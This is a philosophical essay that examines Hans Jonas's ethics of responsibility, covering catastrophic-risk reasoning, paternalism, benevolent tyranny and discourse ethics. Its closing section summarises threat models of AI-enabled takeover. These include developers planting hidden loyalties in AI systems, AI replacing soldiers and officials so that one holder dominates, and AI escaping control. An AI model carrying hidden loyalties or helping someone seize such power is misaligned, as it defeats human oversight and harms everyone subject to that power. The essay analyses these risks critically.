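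Revulsion can also reveal a prejudice. The thought of women voting horrified many people in the nineteenth century. Their horror showed them what they cherished, but what they cherished didn't deserve protection. Jonas leaves room for this when he calls the heuristics of fear "an extremely useful first word" in the search for goodness, and not the last one. Franzini Tibaldeo rejects the view that the whole imperative rests on fear, because Jonas bases it on his theory of value. That is what Jonas intended, but readers who don't accept his axiom about purposes may find that the imperative depends on fear more than he wanted.

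### The worse forecast

Anyone who wants to go ahead with a new technology can point out that the warnings are uncertain. Jonas therefore makes the uncertainty itself a reason for a rule, which he states crudely, by his own account: we should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss.

Jonas gives three reasons for caution. The first is that big undertakings leave little room for error. Experiments fail more often than they succeed, which is fine in small matters but not when a failure is irreversible. Life can survive evolution's countless mistakes because each step is tiny, but technology moves in large steps. The second reason is that technologies gather momentum. We are free to take the first step but much less free to take back the second. For example, a country that depends on artificial fertiliser can't easily stop using it. The third is that we could lose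 "the heritage of a past evolution", including our capacity to judge what is good, and nobody could rebuild it.

You can follow the rule without believing that bad forecasts come true more often. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, reads it as advice about what to do, not what to believe, and compares it to fire insurance. Suppose a policy costs 200 dollars a year and pays 500,000 if your house burns down. One adviser puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 a year, which makes the policy worth 50 dollars. Another says 1 in 1,000, which makes it worth 500. You think there's a 60% chance that the first adviser is right and a 40% chance that the second is. The policy is then worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 500 = 230 dollars to you, so it's worth buying, even though you wouldn't buy it if you followed only the adviser you find more believable.

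Jonas limits his rule to well-grounded possibilities of disaster, "different from mere fearful fantasies". Marta can ignore a radio caller who dreamt that the crop is cursed. But if the crop killed the fungi that keep soil fertile in one agronomist's field trials, she has to take him seriously, even if nine others expect a good harvest.

People who predict disaster hope to be wrong. Jonas says it would be most unjust to mock the alarmists later because things didn't turn out so badly. He is right when the warning prevented the disaster, but a false alarm can look the same afterwards. Before 1 January 2000, governments and firms spent heavily on correcting the dates in their computers, and very little went wrong. People still argue about whether the repairs were the reason, since countries that had done much less also had little trouble. Settling such an argument requires examining how the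 harm was supposed to happen.

### What nobody may stake

Jonas observes that every action is partly a gamble, usually with something that belongs to other people. A driver who overtakes on a bend risks the lives of anyone coming the other way. Nobody could act if morality ruled out all such risks, so Jonas asks only that we not take them lightly.

Jonas is much stricter about staking *everything* other people have. A leader may do this to avert the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. On this view, Churchill could stake Britain's survival on fighting in 1940, since defeat meant Nazi rule. The leader of a safe and fairly prosperous country couldn't do the same to win an empire. In the University of Vienna extracts, Jonas says this condition excludes the great ventures of technology, because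 people undertake them to improve on what they have, or at their most ambitious to create an earthly paradise, rather than to save what exists or end something unbearable.

Whether a technology averts an evil or gains a good depends on what one considers normal. For most of history, a large share of children died before they grew up, and parents in 1700 may have thought this normal. A vaccine that prevents such deaths could count as either rescue or progress. Jonas would surely call it rescue, but then a lot of ordinary technology is rescue too, and a hungry farmer will count more of it as rescue than a professor in New York will.

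Jonas seems to allow no gamble with humanity as a whole. He writes that its existence or essence must never "be made a stake in the hazards of action". A person may risk their own life, but no generation owns humanity, so none may risk it. When deciding how to act, Jonas treats a catastrophe of this order as certain even if it is merely possible. This reverses the method of Descartes, who searched for certainty by treating everything he could doubt as false.

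### A gamble in numbers

Suppose the lives of the present generation have a value of 1 and those of all later generations together have a value of 1,000. If we leave things as they are, the total is 1,001. A new project has a 99% chance of doubling the present generation's share and a 1% chance of ending everything. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Success is worth 1,002 and failure 0, so the expected value is 0.99 × 1,002 = 991.98. Because that is less than 1,001, we should reject the project if we go by expected value, and Jonas would reject it too.

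A government that cared only about people now alive would accept it, because 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 is more than 1. Much of the protection in this example therefore comes from counting later generations at all, which an economist can do without relying on Jonas.

Jonas would still refuse the project if the risk were smaller or the prize larger, but an expected-value calculation could then favor it. With the same prize, the project has the higher expected value once the risk falls just below 0.1%. If success doubles the value of *all* generations, the project has the higher expected value even at a 1% risk, since 0.99 × 2,002 = 1,981.98. The same holds for any risk below 50%.

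His refusal looks better if such offers keep coming. Someone who maximizes expected value will accept each one. After 100 gambles, each with a 1% risk of extinction, there is a 37% chance that anyone is left, and after 500 the chance is less than 1%. The expected value keeps rising only because humanity would be extremely well off in the unlikely case that it survives.

A defender of expected value can reply that we rarely have to choose between gambling now and never gambling. If another generation of research would cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, the present generation keeps its 1 for certain, and later ones can expect 0.999 × 2,000 = 1,998. The total of 1,999 is higher than the 1,981.98 expected from gambling now, so someone maximizing expected value would also wait.

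That leaves gambles that we can't postpone or make safer. Whether Jonas is right to refuse these depends on what the doubling consists of. Refusing does little harm if the doubling would make comfortable people more comfortable. But if it would stop billions of children from dying young, refusing harms them, and Jonas would have to explain why their deaths aren't an evil great enough to justify the risk.

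### Why the loss can't be infinite

If the end of humanity were infinitely bad, as Jonas's axiom about purposes suggests, even the smallest chance of it would outweigh any finite gain, and his ban on risking it would follow directly.

Rendall shows that this argument also counts against the precautions it is meant to support. He starts with Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that we should try to believe in God because any chance of infinite bliss is worth the effort. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that someone who ignores Pascal and goes for a hamburger may still end up believing, so that choice also has infinite expected value. The same problem arises with infinite losses. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of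 it makes both cutting emissions and not cutting them infinitely bad, so we can't use the calculation to choose between them.

Rendall therefore treats the loss as enormous but finite, so probabilities matter again. He keeps Jonas's ban as a practical rule, because we can't calculate reliably every time and will get better results by ruling out apocalyptic gambles, much as a driver does better never to drink before driving than to judge his own alertness each evening. Jonas also speaks of a "pragmatic rule". This is probably the best defence of the ban, though Jonas mainly relied on another. It does give us a reason to break the rule when following it would clearly lead to worse results.

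### One in a billion

Taken literally, the ban forbids even a one-in-a-billion risk. With 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to 8 expected deaths, or about 8,000 if later generations count for as much as in the numerical example. A medicine that would save 100,000 lives seems well worth that. A literal ban would also stop almost everything new, because hardly anyone could prove that a new invention carries a smaller risk.

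Jonas's restriction to well-grounded possibilities doesn't solve this, because the evidence for a risk can be good even when the risk is tiny. Someone who holds one of a billion lottery tickets has a well-grounded possibility of winning. To set aside risks that small, Jonas would need to set a minimum probability.

Very small risk estimates deserve suspicion because, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010, the calculation behind them may be wrong. Suppose physicists report a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that they have made a mistake, and if they have, the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they reported.

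The American physicist Arthur Compton faced such a case during the Second World War, when he and his colleagues had to consider whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Rendall thinks it was reasonable to take this risk into account even if the chance was only about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Jonas's exception for averting the greatest evil might have favoured the project while Germany seemed likely to build the bomb first. That argument would have been much weaker by the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

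### When doing nothing is also a risk

Suppose a comet has a 5% chance of hitting the earth and killing everyone. A rocket could push it aside, but there is a 1% chance that the push will cause the collision. Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's survival seems to forbid the launch, but leaving the rocket on the ground also puts humanity at risk. Jonas can't reply that only actions count, because he holds people responsible for what they fail to do.

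His exception could help him here, if it applies to humanity as well as to nations. Launching the rocket would be the right choice because it would avert the greatest evil, but only because 1% is less than 5%. If the rocket left a 6% chance of collision, the exception would favour keeping it on the ground. So no one can use the exception without comparing probabilities.

Sometimes it is enough to know which risk is larger, as Rendall argues about the climate. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the earth, so we have good reason to think that high emissions are more dangerous than low ones, even if nobody can say how likely the worst outcome is. He thinks that with most other choices, we have no more reason to fear acting than not acting.

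At other times we also need to know how large the difference is. Suppose a second rocket would lower the risk by a further one in a million, but the countries paying for it would have to let 50 million people starve. A rule that always minimises the risk of extinction would require the rocket, even though it would save only about 8,000 expected lives, or 8 million if we include later generations.

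Nuclear power raises the same problem in practice. Rendall reports that Jonas counted reactors among the apocalyptic threats, but a country that closes its reactors and burns coal instead makes global warming worse. Preferring bad forecasts to good ones doesn't help with a choice between two bad forecasts. Jonas probably put reactors in the wrong class, since even a very severe accident would leave most of humanity alive, but judging this requires estimating how far the damage could spread.

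### Paralysis and misplaced fear

Critics have long objected that a rule like Jonas's would stop people from doing anything. The American economist William Nordhaus raised a similar objection to his colleague Martin Weitzman's argument that a small chance of catastrophic warming could dominate climate policy. Nordhaus thought that if we accepted this argument, we would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over all the other infinitely bad possibilities.

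Rendall replies that the rule should cover only a few truly apocalyptic risks, such as runaway climate change and nuclear war. He admits that new technology may add to these risks and make the rule far more restrictive, but argues that the technology would then be the problem and extreme caution would be reasonable. He cites a 10% chance of extinction per century from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries.

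The reply works well for threats to humanity's existence but less well for threats to its essence, which Jonas's ban also protects. Almost any new way of altering the body or mind will seem to someone like a threat to what makes us human. The two halves of the ban can also conflict. A drug that made everyone peaceful might prevent a nuclear war, but it might do so by taking away people's ability to decide for themselves.

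Suárez Muller (2023), in *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism*, complains that Jonas calls one-sidedly for caution, and argues that responsibility takes the courage to overcome fear and work for a better society. Franzini Tibaldeo finds more balance in Jonas, who called hope a condition for action and said fear must not paralyse us. Jonas agreed that some periods need daring more than caution, but he didn't think his own was one of them. He wasn't asking people to do nothing. Suárez Muller still has a point, because we learn little from fear about what to build. People can fear global warming without knowing how to replace a country's power stations, which takes decades of ambitious construction.

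Fear can also make people avoid the wrong danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Jonas could answer that these people feared for their own lives, while his heuristic concerns distant harm to others, which most of us fear too little. A text from STIAS, an institute for advanced study in Stellenbosch, South Africa, argues that the usual rules of expert cost-benefit analysis fail for catastrophes, and that ordinary people's rules of thumb, perhaps including Jonas's, can sometimes be more reliable.

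That may be true when the experts leave the worst case out of their calculations. But even a fear we cultivate on purpose depends on what is easy to picture, and an exploding reactor is easier to picture than the slow loss of topsoil. Fear is therefore a better guide to which dangers we should investigate than to how much we should give up to prevent them.

### How close Jonas came to the precautionary principle

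In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro endorsed a version of the precautionary principle. Their version held that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, writes that scholars generally credit Jonas with the principle's theoretical foundation, though Jonas never mentions the principle.

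Jonas shares the main idea of the precautionary principle, that uncertainty is no excuse for waiting, but he didn't invent the principle. West German environmental policy was already using a *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of taking care in advance, in the early 1970s. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, notes that Jonas never uses that term and instead writes *Vorsicht*, the ordinary German word for caution.

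Guillaume thinks the precautionary principle and Jonas's duty treat risk very differently. The precautionary principle allows provisional measures, which officials adjust as they learn more, and it takes account of cost. In 2013, for example, the European Union restricted three pesticides suspected of harming bees, and in 2018, after reviewing the evidence, it banned all outdoor use of them. It could have lifted the restrictions if the review had found the pesticides safe for bees. Jonas expects the long-term effects of technology to remain uncertain. His duty is absolute, and the possibility of the worst outcome is enough to trigger it.

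Guillaume prefers Jonas's version and considers the official principle too weak for what is at stake. That seems wrong for pesticides. Officials can correct a mistake about bees if they notice it in time, and an absolute ban on every suspect chemical would cost farmers a great deal. Jonas's stricter rule makes more sense when a single failure would leave nobody to review the evidence. Guillaume admits that the rule relies on a disputed metaphysics and may be hard to combine with democratic procedures. Voters can argue about studies of bees much more easily than they can argue with someone who treats a possible catastrophe as certain.

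## The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing people's own choices for their own good. Several critics think Jonas's theory encourages it, because a leader who treats a possible catastrophe as certain may soon lose patience with voters who don't. Jokubaitis thinks Jonas's ethics of responsibility is inseparable from paternalistic politics and therefore incompatible with liberal democracy.

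The charge of paternalism fits only part of what Jonas proposes. If a government rations petrol to protect people who will live in 2150, it restricts drivers for the good of others, so the ration is no more paternalistic than a speed limit outside a school. Even John Stuart Mill, the English liberal who argued in 1859 that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, could accept the ration. Kolednjak (2025), in *The Limits of Tolerance and Responsibility*, objects that Mill thought of harms as direct, local and reversible. Mill probably did, but his principle doesn't require the victims to be alive already.

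Kolednjak wants to make tolerance subordinate to the survival of humanity. She notes that Voltaire defended tolerance because everyone makes mistakes, but she argues that with technology this powerful, uncertainty calls for restraint instead. That seems reasonable, provided we remember that the people imposing restraint make mistakes too. Jonas and the liberals can agree that a government may limit consumption. They disagree mainly about who sets the limits and how those people treat everyone subject to the limits.

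### Adults in the infant's place

Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, follows Apel and objects that Jonas reduces responsibility to a hierarchical relation between two parties. He thinks this is clearest in Jonas's models, the parent with a child and the politician with citizens. Citizens, unlike infants, can speak, refuse and judge, and a theory that starts from the infant may have no place for what they say.

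Jonas replies that upbringing aims at independence. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects parents of wanting to keep their children dependent, but it does not answer a woman of fifty who objects to her government's paternalism, because her upbringing ended thirty years ago. A government that tells her it is deciding for her now so that she can decide for herself later is treating her as a child.

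Suppose a surgeon has three patients who will die without an operation: a newborn, a man knocked unconscious by a car, and Ines, an adult who is awake. All three depend on the surgeon equally, and she has the same power over each. She asks the newborn's parents, and for the unconscious man she goes by what he would probably want. But she has to ask Ines, and if Ines understands the facts and says no, the surgeon may not operate.

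So need and power make the surgeon responsible for all three patients without settling who decides. Ines's refusal limits what other people may do for her good. Jonas could say that making her own decisions is part of her good, and that the surgeon has to look after that part too. This is true, but it doesn't explain the limit. If her choice were only one part of her good, the surgeon could weigh it against another thirty years of life and would usually decide that the years matter more.

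Jonas recognized the danger of paternalism when he wrote about medicine. In a 1969 essay on medical experiments, he argued that researchers should look for volunteers first among the people who understand the experiment best and depend on them least, beginning with themselves. He put hospital patients near the end of the list, partly because they find it hard to refuse. In 1978, a year before his main book, he argued that dying patients may refuse treatment and have a right to know the truth about their condition.

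When a citizen rejects the petrol ration, his refusal affects other people, whereas Ines's mostly affects herself. He shouldn't be able to block the ration alone, but he can argue and vote against it, and if he loses he has still taken part as an adult. Whether Jonas treats adults as infants therefore depends less on his example of the newborn than on whether he would let citizens argue and vote when the stakes are very high.

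### The well-meaning tyranny

In the fifth chapter of his book, Jonas assumes that a universal catastrophe will follow if things go on as they are. People in rich countries would have to consume less, and he doubts that they will voluntarily give up much for later generations or poorer nations. He asks whether a Marxist or a liberal capitalist state is better placed to reduce consumption.

Jonas credits one-party rule with a practical advantage. Its leaders can act without consent from below, so they can carry out measures against the immediate interests of the people affected, which elected governments find very difficult. He calls this an advantage of tyranny, though the tyranny would have to be "well-intentioned, well-informed" and "possessed of the right insights" (quoted in Dinneen). Jonas is also impressed by Marxism's ability to make people enthusiastic about sacrifice. The liberal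 state, in his view, protects people's safety and otherwise leaves them alone, so they think more about their rights than their duties.

The American historian Richard Wolin complained that readers had entirely neglected these political chapters, and drew attention to the benign tyranny in them. The chapters reminded the Italian philosopher Pier Paolo Portinaro of Leo Strauss, a friend of Jonas who believed that past philosophers had hidden their real views from most readers. Portinaro also compared Jonas's ambiguity about tyranny to that of Plato, who went to Syracuse and tried without success to turn its young tyrant into a philosopher.

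Kerry Whiteside, an American political scientist, thinks Jonas's reasoning leads to ecological authoritarianism. On his reading, most people find the science hard and don't want to change their habits, so the few who understand it will have to rule. He also thinks the book unfairly compares actual democracies with an idealised communist state. Dinneen replies that Jonas goes on to examine real communist countries and their difficulties, which answers the complaint about fairness but not the worry about who is to rule.

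Dinneen instead reads Jonas's discussion of tyranny as a use of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes tyranny to frighten people into restraint while they can still choose it, much as Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might put readers off a life of drugged contentment. This fits a later remark in the book, that the solution must come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". But such a warning only works if there is some truth in it, and Dinneen accepts that compulsion would become necessary once people had crossed certain natural limits. His reading explains why Jonas brought up tyranny, but it does not show that Jonas would have opposed one in an emergency.

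The best objection to the tyranny Jonas describes is that nobody can ensure a tyrant will have the right qualities. Suppose an elected government has a 40% chance of adopting the limits that a crisis requires, a tyrant of the kind Jonas describes has a 90% chance, and any other tyrant has a 10% chance. Tyranny is then more likely to succeed only if the chance of getting the right kind of tyrant is above 37.5%. These invented figures show how much the case for tyranny depends on Jonas's three adjectives.

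The dangers Jonas worried about also last for generations, so a tyranny would need several good rulers in succession to deal with them. If each new ruler has a 70% chance of being the right kind, the chance of getting three in a row is about 34%. The subjects of a tyranny may have to wait for a bad ruler to die, while an electorate can dismiss a bad government after a few years.

Jonas's own rule for such cases was to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He applied it to technology but not, in this chapter, to constitutions. The bad forecast for a tyranny is that it turns cruel or stupid and nobody can remove it. Jonas, who left Germany in 1933, already knew this danger. Dinneen himself asks whether a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny has ever existed, and says the idea sounds like a modest utopian hope, which is awkward in a book that attacks utopias.

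### The good lie

People may not agree to consume less when told a grim truth, so Jonas also considers the use of a lie, referring to Plato's "noble lie". In the *Republic*, the rulers tell the citizens that a god mixed gold, silver or baser metals into them before birth, so that everyone will accept a fixed place in the city.

In Jonas's version, leaders would present fear as hope. People would live frugally because they believed a better society was coming, while their leaders knew that the frugality only prevented ruin. On equality, he similarly says that the closer a society comes to real justice, the better, but that where it falls short, "it must look that way". He imagines a new Machiavelli who would teach this to politicians in strict secrecy. Vittorio Hösle, who had doubted the step from purposes to value, admired the passage as a subtle piece of political philosophy.

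Jonas is uneasy about mass deception and calls it a dangerous game, though he also suspects that politics may eventually have nothing else to offer. He then wonders whether he has underestimated people. Perhaps the truth can inspire the many as well as the few, a possibility he calls "the better hope in dark times".

Marianna Gensabella Furnari, an Italian philosopher, finds the lie self-contradictory because it tries to impose a responsibility that ought to come from freedom. A defender could answer that reservoirs fill up whatever people's reasons for saving water, but the lie would also damage the policy. A woman who thinks that saving water will bring about paradise will ask after twenty years why it hasn't come. If she knows that she is preventing a shortage, she can check the level of the reservoir. She might also notice that it is full and that the officials have miscalculated, which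 she couldn't do without knowing what the saving is for.

The lie also defeats Jonas's own method. He wants people to learn what they value by picturing what they could lose, and they can't do this if their leaders have disguised the danger. It is also hard to see why a dying man has a right to the truth about his body if a nation has no right to the truth about its future. Jonas could say that the patient's knowledge puts nobody else at risk. That is a real difference, but it justifies deceiving people only if knowing the truth would make them behave worse, and Jonas was unsure whether it would.

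Dinneen suggests that Jonas's philosophy may itself be tailored to its audience. In a note, Jonas admits that his axiom about purposes "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views, and Dinneen takes this as a sign that Jonas argued from political urgency rather than certainty. He may be right, but Jonas published the admission in a book that sold well, which suggests that he wasn't hiding a plan to deceive the public.

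### What Jonas said later

Jonas kept the passages on tyranny, the noble lie and the new Machiavelli in the 1984 English edition. He could have removed them, since he translated the book himself, with the help of David Herr.

Jonas received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade in 1987 and gave a speech on technology, freedom and duty. Robert Spaemann gave the laudation, printed in the prize booklet, Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels (1987). Spaemann defined peace very broadly, as the easily disturbed normality of life, and saw the award as a sign that people were becoming aware of a threat to it. This is a fair description of what Jonas wanted to protect, but it doesn't help with the political question, because a competent tyranny could preserve that sort of peace too.

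Some of his last remarks are much friendlier to public argument. In a speech that Burckhart quotes at length, Jonas, speaking as an old man who had often found words powerless, told his listeners that fatalism would be a deadly sin, because people who think a disaster is inevitable help to bring it about. He urged them to believe that what they think, say and spread among themselves affects events, and he ended by asking them to take part and to interfere. This appeal is hard to reconcile with a plan to lead people by secret teaching. In another late text he spoke of a common guilt that unites humanity and a common responsibility to which everyone is called, which differs from the one-sided responsibility of a parent for an infant.

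Jonas's conversations from the same years are less reassuring. Burckhart writes that Jonas asked several times how much people accustomed to a sheltered democracy could be expected to bear when a catastrophe was near. On Burckhart's reading, Jonas struggled with this but kept the preservation of nature first, even though that could have meant suspending democracy.

Jonas didn't retract the passage in these remarks. He could consistently urge people to act while they were free and also believe that force would be justified if they didn't, and the formula "freely if possible, compelled if necessary" had always included both positions. To retract the passage, he would have had to say that compulsion by an unelected ruler would be wrong even if people failed to act freely, or that it would never work. His speech about fatalism stressed freedom, but on Burckhart's account he didn't reject compulsion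 in the conversations.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, would object to Jonas's tyrant even if she were kind, well informed and right about everything. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, without the other having any control over the interference.

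Pettit later took an example from Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do nearly anything she likes, but only with his permission. So she has to watch his moods, flatter him and hide things from him, as people in her position generally do. A woman who could lead the same life without needing her husband's permission would be free in a way that Nora isn't.

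By Jonas's standards, a ruler can do her whole duty and remain a tyrant. If she looks after her subjects' lives and higher interests, and even trains able successors, Jonas has little reason to criticise her. Pettit's argument identifies the remaining problem, which is that her subjects cannot stop her if she changes her mind. This is equally true when she restricts them for other people's sake, so the point about Mill and the petrol ration does not answer the objection.

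A newborn has to depend on adults, but other people can limit what those adults may do. A midwife visits, a grandmother notices bruises, and a court can take the child away. Ines is as helpless as the newborn while she is under anaesthetic, but she has agreed to only one operation, the surgeon's colleagues are watching, and she can sue afterwards. The surgeon remains fully responsible, but other people can also judge how she acts. Jonas's theory allows such checks but doesn't require them.

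People born in 2150 can't sue anyone alive today, so they can't use Pettit's usual remedy, which is to let people contest the power that others have over them. People alive today can contest that power on their behalf, more easily where citizens are free to take a government to court. Making living people powerless too would not give the unborn any more power.

Pettit doesn't show that freedom outweighs everything else. If the only choices were a kind tyrant and extinction, most people would choose the tyrant. But the tyrant's supporters have to show that nothing short of tyranny would prevent extinction, and that they have a way to keep her kind. If that way were reliable, somebody could control her, so she would not quite be a tyrant.

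### Who decides what is genuine

Jonas wants to preserve *genuine* human life, so someone has to judge what is genuine. By what moral right can we assume that later generations will share our preferences among values? Jonas faces this question over biomedicine, and it applies to his own theory as well. Jokubaitis draws the harshest conclusion, that a technocratic government that controlled everything to protect genuine human life could end by dehumanising people completely.

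Deciding for the unborn isn't objectionable in the way that deciding for Ines would be, because they can't tell us what they want and we shape their lives even if we try not to. The danger is that we leave them a world that suits us and claim that it suits human beings in general. Jonas answers that we should keep possibilities open, above all the possibility of acting responsibly, and let later people choose among them.

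Nobody can keep every possibility open, and whatever adults decide for a child will rule some out. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents in Wisconsin could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, although state law required attendance until sixteen. Joel Feinberg discussed the ruling in an essay on what he called a child's right to an open future. A girl who leaves school at fourteen to work on a farm will find it hard to become a doctor, but two years at a modern high school might well end her chances of living contentedly as an Amish farmer.

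So Jonas needs to say which possibilities matter most, which means making the judgement he hoped to leave to others. The best candidate is the ability to question what one has inherited. Parents can bring up their children in a strict religion, and some of the children will leave it. If a government altered human genes so that nobody could doubt what they had learnt in childhood, no later generation could reconsider the decision. On this test, a strictly religious society would still count as genuinely human, even if we disliked living in it, but the genetically altered society would not.

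This imposes much less on people than a complete picture of the good life would, but it isn't neutral. A community that prizes obedience to God may think that doubt is a defect and that its descendants would be better off without it. We would have to tell that community that it may teach obedience but may not make disobedience impossible. That seems right to me, but it rests on a view about what matters in human beings.

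Jokubaitis's fear is therefore justified if one group permanently controls the definition of humanity. A ruler who fixed the definition for good, even with the best one yet found, would take away people's ability to question inherited ideas, which the definition was supposed to protect. If "genuine" includes that ability, Jonas's own theory gives him a reason to leave the meaning of the word open to public argument. His fifth chapter pays too little attention to this reason.

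### Survival and an equal say

Apel agreed with Jonas about the danger, and *Ética da responsabilidade e ética do discurso* (dos Santos, 2010) shows how close their descriptions of it are. Both thought that technology had made human action global and that the morality of small groups was no longer adequate. Apel added that, paradoxically, people had never needed a universal ethics so urgently, yet justifying one had never seemed so impossible, because they had come to regard only science and logic as rational. He didn't want to justify one with metaphysics, which a sceptic can simply reject.

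Apel started instead from what people do when they argue. If I claim that something is true or right, I invite anyone to object, and I grant that they have as much right to speak as I do. So I already rely on the idea of a community in which everyone can argue freely and as an equal. No actual community is like that, and according to Toya, Apel derived two duties from the gap between the ideal community and the real one. The first is to secure the survival of humanity as the real community in which people argue, and the second is to bring that community closer to the ideal.

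Apel thought that survival is a necessary condition of the ideal and that the ideal gives survival its point, so securing survival must not mean giving up equal participation. A regime that kept people alive by permanently silencing them would abandon the ideal that gives survival its point. In an essay from the 1980s, Apel also worried that preserving the species is compatible with letting the poor part of humanity die so that the rest can survive. He is right that the command that there be a humanity doesn't by itself rule this out, though Jonas would have been appalled by it and could object on other grounds, such as the claims of existing people in need.

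Apel can't forbid every restriction on equal participation, because nobody can participate if everybody dies. If a mayor gives orders without a debate during a week of floods, her town hasn't abandoned equal participation, provided the council can meet again afterwards and call her to account. Apel allowed people to depart from the rules of free argument when others refused to follow them, as long as those departing from the rules preserved what had already been achieved and worked towards making such departures unnecessary. The tyranny doesn't meet these conditions because its subjects can't end it.

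Jonas would most likely reply that the unborn can't take part in the argument. He came close to saying so in an interview that Toya cites. Asked whether replacing Kant's solitary reasoner with a community of people who argue could improve the foundations of ethics, he said yes, but added that this would cover only beings who already exist. Toya knows of no other place where Jonas answers discourse ethics.

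Jonas's point that people count even if they can't take part in a decision is a good reply to anyone who thinks that agreement among the living is enough. Suppose a village of 100 adults could drill a deep well that would double their harvests for forty years and then leave the ground dry for good. Even if all 100 voted for it, they could still wrong the people who will live there later. But the later villagers' lack of a vote doesn't justify taking the vote away from the present ones or letting one of them decide for the other 99.

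### Responsible for someone, and to someone

Dietrich Böhler and Holger Burckhart tried to join Jonas's theory with Apel's, a project Böhler has worked on for decades. The Hans Jonas centre in Berlin was founded after Jonas received an honorary doctorate in the city in 1992. In *Was gilt*, Böhler (2019) gives the centre's motto as responsibility for the future with ethics in dialogue. The first part reflects Jonas's theory and the second Apel's.

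Böhler takes from Jonas the idea that a person who argues is also a body that can starve or suffocate. Apel had described people who argue rather abstractly, as beings who can give reasons. If they are also living creatures, argument depends on food, clean water and a tolerable climate as well. Böhler therefore holds that people can sincerely defend a proposal only if it is compatible with protecting humanity as part of living nature and with the human rights and social conditions that make fair discussion possible. A tyranny that saved the climate would meet the first requirement but violate the second.

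Burckhart ends with four imperatives, perhaps in answer to Jonas's four. We should preserve conditions that make dialogue possible, promote situations that will make it possible, prevent circumstances that restrict it, and ensure that a life capable and worthy of meaning can continue. He also rejects Jonas's view of where the duty comes from. He says we are responsible because we would otherwise destroy the basis on which anything we say makes sense, and not only because we have power. Those who can't put forward their own interests, including the unborn, need advocates, and anyone who restricts people's freedom has to justify this to everybody.

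Toya thinks the merger loses too much of Jonas's ethics. For Jonas, every living thing has a claim on us, and people feel this before they have a theory. If the duty comes from the conditions of argument, it covers only those who can argue, or may one day. Apel and Böhler call children and future people potential partners, but Toya replies that we can't know in advance who will turn out to be one. He also points out that Jonas's responsibility extends beyond my own community to someone who may never be like me, whereas Böhler turns the other person into a fellow member. Wolfgang Kuhlmann, himself a discourse ethicist, grants that Jonas's theory has a great advantage in dealing with the future because it starts from unequal relations.

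Discourse ethics doesn't have to explain why the unborn matter, though Toya's objections would be convincing if it did. Böhler, whom Burckhart quotes, makes the more useful point that Jonas concentrates on what we are responsible *for* and neglects the people *to* whom we have to justify ourselves. As Jonas explains, the surgeon is responsible for the newborn because he needs her and she can help. She is also responsible to his parents, her colleagues and perhaps a court, and she owes them an explanation whether or not the newborn is a potential partner in argument.

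Jonas and Apel complement each other in the same way in the village example. Jonas explains why the later inhabitants count, and Apel explains why those who speak for them have to persuade their neighbours instead of deceiving or commanding them. But if these advocates lose and the village votes 60 to 40 for the well, the later inhabitants will have no water, even though their case was heard fairly.

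One remedy is to require 75 votes out of 100 for anything irreversible. The 60 would then fall short without anyone setting up a tyranny or telling a lie. The villagers would have to adopt the rule before they knew which of their projects it would stop. They would also have to word it carefully, because if the pump were already running and the rule required 75 votes for any change, a minority of 26 could keep it running until the ground was dry.

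## What the theory asks of those who hold decisive AI

A voting rule protects the later villagers only if the people who run the pump have to obey it. So far, nobody has been strong enough to ignore everyone else for long, because a ruler needs soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, and they can refuse. Artificial intelligence might change this, and a few writers have begun to apply Jonas's ethics to it.

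### What would make AI decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let someone dominate the world. Following him, we can call AI decisive if it would let whoever controls it overcome the combined resistance of everyone else. A holder is a person, company or government that controls such AI. AI systems might also escape everyone's control, but that is a different problem. A decisive system that obeys one person perfectly still makes that person a holder.

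Whether a system is decisive depends on what other people have. A system that might be decisive in a world of ordinary armies would not be if five governments ran systems like it. It also depends on what the holder could do rather than what she has done. A holder who has never harmed anyone still has decisive power, just as Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* controls Nora's life even on the days when he lets her do as she likes.

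*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how somebody could get that far. AI systems could replace soldiers, officials and workers, and a leader could make these systems loyal only to him. Their developers could give them hidden loyalties or keep the strongest ones for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that works as well as a person. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain for the same work, which may be wrong.

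Forethought is mainly concerned with coups in a single state, and such a coup would not be enough to make anyone a holder in Bostrom's sense. But if that state were far ahead of all others in AI, whoever seized it might be able to dominate the rest of the world too.

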